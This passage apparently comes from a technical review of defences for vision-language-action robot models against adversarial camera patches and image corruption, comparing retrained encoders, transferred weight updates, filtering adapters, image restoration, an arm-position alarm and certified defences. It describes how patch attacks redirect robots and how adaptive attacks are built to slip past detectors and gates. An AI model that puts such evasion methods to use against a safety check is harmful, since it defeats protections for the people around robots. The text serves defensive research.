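| DINOv2 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 70.3 |

FARE protected all three encoders about equally well, so training with captions made no difference here. Surprisingly, it also improved the results on clean images. In image classification, however, FARE lowered the same CLIP model's accuracy on clean images from 70.1 to 61.2 percent on ImageNet and from 71.7 to 56.6 percent on average over 13 other datasets. Under attack, the protected model's accuracy was 20.0 percent on ImageNet and 23.5 percent on the other datasets, compared with zero for the original model.

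Neither test shows how much performance a robot would lose by using FARE, because both use a single vector for the whole image and don't measure whether the encoder still represents where things are.

Xu and colleagues, who designed the EDPA patch attack, adapted the idea to patches and to OpenVLA. With $x\oplus\delta$ for an image with the patch $\delta$ pasted in, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,\big\|f(x)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2+(1-\alpha)\,\big\|f(x\oplus\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

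with $\alpha=0.5$. The first term keeps clean images close to their old features. FARE can do without it, but no patch leaves every image unchanged, so here it has to be explicit. Training alternates between improving the patch by one step and updating the encoder. Every 1,000 steps the patch starts again from random noise, so the encoder is exposed to many half-finished patches instead of a single finished one.

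The next table gives OpenVLA's failure rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO groups from the paper's results for each group.

| Image | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random patch | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| EDPA | 100.0 | 65.8 |

Xu and colleagues report that retraining reduced failure rates by 19.1 percentage points under UADA and 36.0 points under UPA. The defended robot still fails most of its attempts under all three computed attacks. With an EDPA patch in view, it fails 39.4 percent of the spatial tasks and 91.2 percent of the long ones. Retraining also raised failures on clean inputs by an average of 1.5 points, though they rose by 5.3 points on the object tasks and fell by 4.1 points on the goal tasks.

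After retraining, a random patch does almost no harm, although it hides as much of the scene as before. Most of the harm it did to the original OpenVLA therefore probably came from the encoder's reaction to its texture, not from the loss of part of the view. The encoder may instead have learned to fill in what is missing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that patches sometimes covered important objects during training, and in those cases the loss trains the encoder to produce tokens for the hidden object. Filling in could work in LIBERO, where scenes vary little, but in a real kitchen it could give the robot tokens for a cup that somebody has since moved.

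### Adding a defence learned on other tasks

Developers often fine-tune a separate model for each group of tasks, and each one would need its own adversarial training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether they could train the defence on some tasks and add it to models for others. They first defended the OpenVLA-OFT models for spatial and object tasks with Xu and colleagues' method. For each model $i$, they recorded how the training had changed the encoder's weights:

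$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i$$

They then added such an update to the encoders of the goal-task and long-task models, which had no adversarial training. This requires all the encoders to have the same architecture and starting weights.

Averaging the two updates causes a problem of scale. If two arrows of length 1 point in directions at right angles, their average has a length of only 0.71. The two real updates were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.09, and their average had a length of 7.8, compared with 10.6 for the updates themselves. The method, SN-TRV, keeps the direction of the average $\bar\Delta$ and restores the length:

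$$\Delta=\frac{r}{\|\bar\Delta\|_2}\,\bar\Delta,\qquad r=\tfrac12\big(\|\Delta_1\|_2+\|\Delta_2\|_2\big)$$

In this case, the formula multiplies the average of the two updates by 1.35. The formula does not guarantee that this length is best for a new task, so Zhang and colleagues also tried four other factors. Results were only slightly worse with 1.25 and 1.41. With a factor of 2, which adds the two updates, success on clean long tasks fell to 76.8 percent.

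The table gives success rates in percent when both camera images contain EDPA patches. The "old patch" was computed for the undefended model, and each "new patch" for the model in its row.

| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, old patch | Goal, new patch | Long, no patch | Long, old patch | Long, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 93.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Update from spatial tasks | 93.0 | 87.2 | 72.6 | 90.2 | 68.6 | 34.6 |
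| Plain average of two updates | 94.6 | 76.6 | 61.4 | 90.4 | 62.0 | 28.6 |
| SN-TRV | 97.2 | 95.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| Adversarial training on the task itself | 96.4 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

A single update taken from another task prevents most of the failures under the old patch, so the encoder's vulnerability to EDPA must have largely the same cause across tasks. SN-TRV works almost as well as training on the task itself, with almost no loss in clean performance for these models. Clean losses were larger elsewhere, where π0 lost 5.2 points on the long group and OpenVLA lost 4.8 on the goal group.

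On long tasks, adversarial training appears to defend almost completely against the old patch, but task success halves under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes a new patch for the retrained encoder. Some of the apparent protection came from testing with a patch that no longer fitted the encoder.

The two papers report different results for OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' defence under EDPA. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 60.4 percent on the goal tasks and 27.6 percent on the long ones, while Xu and colleagues' failure rates imply only 26.1 and 8.8 percent. The patches may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used patches computed for the undefended model. If Xu and colleagues computed new ones for the retrained encoder, success rates would probably be lower. Differences in training could also be responsible.

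A second limit, more serious for a developer, is that the defence hardly works against AGSD, an attack that redirects the model's attention. On OpenVLA, the model trained against EDPA succeeded in 2.8 percent of goal tasks under AGSD, and the one with the borrowed update succeeded in 2.0 percent. With updates from another training method, SARF, the success rate was 71.8 percent under AGSD and 72.4 percent under EDPA. SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, which several of the same researchers wrote, so AGSD is not an independent test of SARF. A borrowed update evidently transfers both the protection and the weaknesses of its source.

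Zhang and colleagues also printed EDPA patches and placed them in front of a real arm controlled by π0. For each of four tasks, they took the updates from two other tasks and ran 100 trials per condition. Average success was 68.0 percent without a patch and 20.3 percent with one. With the patch present, SN-TRV raised success to 45.8 percent, recovering about half of the loss, and adversarial training on the task itself raised it to 48.5 percent. A single borrowed update gave 27.5 percent, so the strong result for single updates in simulation did not carry over to the real arm.

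The trial's results omit the defended robot's success rate without a patch, so how much the defence reduces normal performance on real hardware is unknown. The trial also had no control with a random printed patch. Random patches became almost harmless after the encoder's training in simulation, so some of the 25-point gain on the real arm could come from better tolerance of any unusual sticker.

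### A filter between the encoder and the language model

A developer can also leave the encoder as it is and change what reaches the language model. When Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, followed the features of noisy images through VLA-Adapter, they found that much of the degradation appeared at the projector. They therefore replaced the projector with one based on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data without losing what a task needs:

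$$\min\; I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $X$ is the encoder's output, $Z$ is what the language model receives, and $S$ is the information needed to choose an action. The first term favours discarding information about the image, and the second favours keeping what is needed to choose the action.

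No one can calculate these quantities directly for a robot, so the adapter uses an approximation. The encoder's output is a table with a row for each image token and a column for each feature. An ordinary projector processes one row at a time. The new adapter measures how strongly each pair of columns varies together across the image and turns the result into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$A=\text{sigmoid}\big(\tau\,Q^{\top}K\big),\qquad Z=VA$$

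$K$ is the table itself, $Q$ and $V$ are learned versions of it, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. Fu and colleagues reason that the gates should block noisy features, because features of real objects vary together and sensor noise does not. The formula only partly supports this, because a sigmoid returns one half for an input of zero. A feature unrelated to the others is therefore halved rather than blocked, unless the learned $Q$ makes the input negative.

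The adapter runs alongside an ordinary projector, and the model adds the two outputs. This second path preserves fine detail. Without it, the average number of consecutive CALVIN tasks completed on clean images fell from 4.17 to 1.64 out of five.

Fu and colleagues tested the policy on up to 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, none of which appeared in training. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four LIBERO groups.

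| Robot model | Clean images | Strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.8 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.6 | 58.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.8 | 62.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.2 | 40.3 |
| StableVLA | 96.7 | 67.4 |

Only the comparison between the last two rows comes close to isolating the projector's effect. They differ by 27 points under corruption, with no loss on clean images. Fu and colleagues also adjusted how often the ordinary projector was switched off during training for each kind of task, so part of the gain may come from that tuning. The benefit was much smaller on CALVIN, where under the strongest corruption VLA-Adapter completed 1.44 tasks in a row on average and StableVLA completed 1.51.

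The StableVLA paper tested three models on a real two-armed robot, adding digital noise and blur to the images, smearing oil on the lens and covering it with plastic. Averaged over these conditions, StableVLA's success rate fell by 12 to 18 percentage points depending on the task, VLA-Adapter's by 25 to 49, and π0.5's by 30 to 42. π0.5 started from a higher success rate and still succeeded more often than StableVLA on three of the four tasks, so the paper's conclusion that StableVLA surpasses π0.5 under corruption holds only for the size of the drop. With ten attempts per task and condition, the differences between those two models' success rates under corruption are uncertain, but StableVLA's advantage over VLA-Adapter is consistent across all four tasks.

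These trials tested the adapter on image corruption, not adversarial patches, and there are reasons to doubt that it would stop a patch. The gates are the same for every image token, so they can weaken a feature across the whole image but cannot discard the tokens that a patch covers. An attacker who has the weights can also compute gradients through the gates and search for a pattern that gets past them.

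### Repairing or altering the picture

In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network, CRT, to restore damaged camera images without changing the robot model. CRT's training loss mainly measures how closely the restored image matches the original's pixels and local structure. A smaller term discourages blur by training CRT to produce images that are hard for a second network to distinguish from real ones. CRT adds 10 to 50 milliseconds per step.

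The table gives success rates in percent on ten long LIBERO tasks.

| Damage to the image | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

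For π0.5, CRT almost cancels the effect of heavy black lines. It also makes the robot perform worse under Gaussian noise, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list that result among the recoveries. With CRT, SmolVLA loses 10 points on clean images in LIBERO and 11 in Meta-World, but on Meta-World it does better under all five kinds of damage. The researchers suggest switching CRT on only when the system detects damage, which would avoid most of the loss on clean images.

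The recovery from the black square is suspiciously good, because the square covers the middle of the workspace and a network can only guess at objects that are completely hidden. CRT's training images came from successful runs of the same ten tasks, with the same five kinds of damage, so it could largely reproduce what appeared there in training. In an unfamiliar scene, it might add an object that does not exist. The trial also included no adversarial patches, and a network that repairs images gives an attacker another set of weights to attack.

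Simpler defences that need no training include compressing the image, reducing its number of colours and adding random noise. These may destroy the fine pattern that an attack depends on, much as resizing defeats faint noise computed for DINOv2. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested all three against their own attack, DURA, which uses an image generator to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures. Even with the strongest JPEG compression, OpenVLA failed 90 percent of its tasks and π0-FAST failed all of them. With fewer colours or added noise, the models failed 98 to 100 percent of the time. Without a patch, OpenVLA and π0-FAST failed about 23 and 14 percent of the time, and with an ordinary picture in its place, about 40 and 21 percent.

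DURA's patches have smoother textures than those of older attacks, which is probably why compression removes so little of what makes them effective. The defences weakened the attacker's control slightly. In some OpenVLA task groups, the robot followed the attacker's chosen movement less often under strong compression, but it rarely went back to doing the task correctly. Since these defences already fail against the existing attack, testing them against an adaptive one would add little evidence that they are inadequate.

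### Comparing the seen arm with the joint readings

A patch can change what a robot sees but not the angles of its joints. Wang and colleagues, who found that several patch attacks disturb the features of the robot's own arm, turned this into an alarm. The system takes the joint readings, a three-dimensional model of the arm and the camera's known position, and calculates which image tokens should show the arm. It then scores every token by how much it resembles the arm's usual features, and converts the scores into weights $q_k$ that sum to one. The discrepancy is

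$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k q_k\,\min_{j\in R}\|p_k-p_j\|_2^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the position of token $k$ and $R$ is the set of tokens where the arm should be. If all the weight lies on the real arm, $D$ is zero. If a patch ten squares away attracts half of the weight, $D$ rises to about seven squares. The system raises an alarm when $D$ passes a threshold.

After an alarm, the system uses the gradient of $D$ to find the pixels that contribute most to the discrepancy, ignoring those where the arm should be. It then blocks the most suspicious tokens from the encoder's attention, a few at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or it has blocked the maximum number of tokens allowed.

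The method changes no weights and needs no examples of attacks. It therefore reduces performance when there is no attack mainly through false alarms, which make the system hide part of the scene. A knocked camera could cause false alarms because the system would then miscalculate where the arm appears in the image. A developer would have to recalibrate the camera whenever it moves.

Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. One penalises changes to the arm's features, and the other includes the discrepancy $D$ in the attack's objective to find a patch that causes failure without raising $D$. They report that both changes made the attack less effective. This is better evidence than a test with only old patches, because it suggests that an attacker must do less damage to stay hidden.

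The check's usefulness depends on the size of that trade-off, and UADA remained effective under a weak penalty on the arm's features. A developer would want to know how often a single patch both stays below the threshold and makes the robot fail. The check might also miss attacks such as OAPA, which seem to work without making the robot lose track of its arm. Wang and colleagues did not test OAPA.

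### Certified defences

Testing a defence with adaptive attacks can show only that it resists those particular attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack in a stated set can change the result. Zhang and colleagues cite CertVLA, a 2026 method, as a certified defence of VLAs against physical visual attacks.

For image classifiers, proofs of this type usually assume that the attacker controls one connected patch, no larger than a fixed size, and can put anything inside it. In one common method, the classifier casts one vote for each narrow vertical band of the image, using only the pixels in that band. If the bands are $s$ pixels wide and start at every pixel column, a patch $m$ pixels wide can touch at most $m+s-1$ of them. Changing a vote from the right class to a wrong one can cut the right class's lead by two, so the patch cannot change the result if that lead is more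 than $2(m+s-1)$ votes.

The guarantee covers only one sticker, up to the assumed size limit. The size limit matters more for a robot than for a photo classifier, because a sticker fills more of the picture as a wrist camera approaches it. A proof that each movement stays within certain bounds would also not by itself prove that the robot completes the task, since small deviations can add up over hundreds of steps.

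### Starting from a robust encoder

The robot trials above start from ordinary encoders or finished robot models. None trains a robot policy on an encoder that was already made robust, such as a FARE version of CLIP or DINOv2. This would be simple to try. Croce and colleagues note that a FARE version of CLIP can directly replace the original in a VLM, because its features for clean images stay close to the original's.

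Without a trial of a robust encoder in a robot model, nobody can tell whether its robustness would survive robot training. Ordinary demonstrations contain no attacked images, so the action loss does not train the encoder to keep its resistance, and retraining on one kind of disturbance has often made robots perform worse under others. Freezing the encoder would preserve its robustness, but in some training recipes freezing greatly lowers the success rate. Resistance to faint noise may also give little protection against a patch.

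It is equally uncertain how much a robust encoder would reduce a policy's performance on unattacked images. The robust CLIP lost 9 to 15 points when naming objects but improved at judging similarity, and a grasp might depend on the detail it lost or on the structure it kept. Researchers could test this by training one policy design on the same demonstrations with an ordinary SigLIP and with a robust version, keeping each encoder frozen in one run and retraining it in another. They would then need to compute new adversarial patches for each of the four policies. The same experiment could also test patches computed from the public robust encoder alone.
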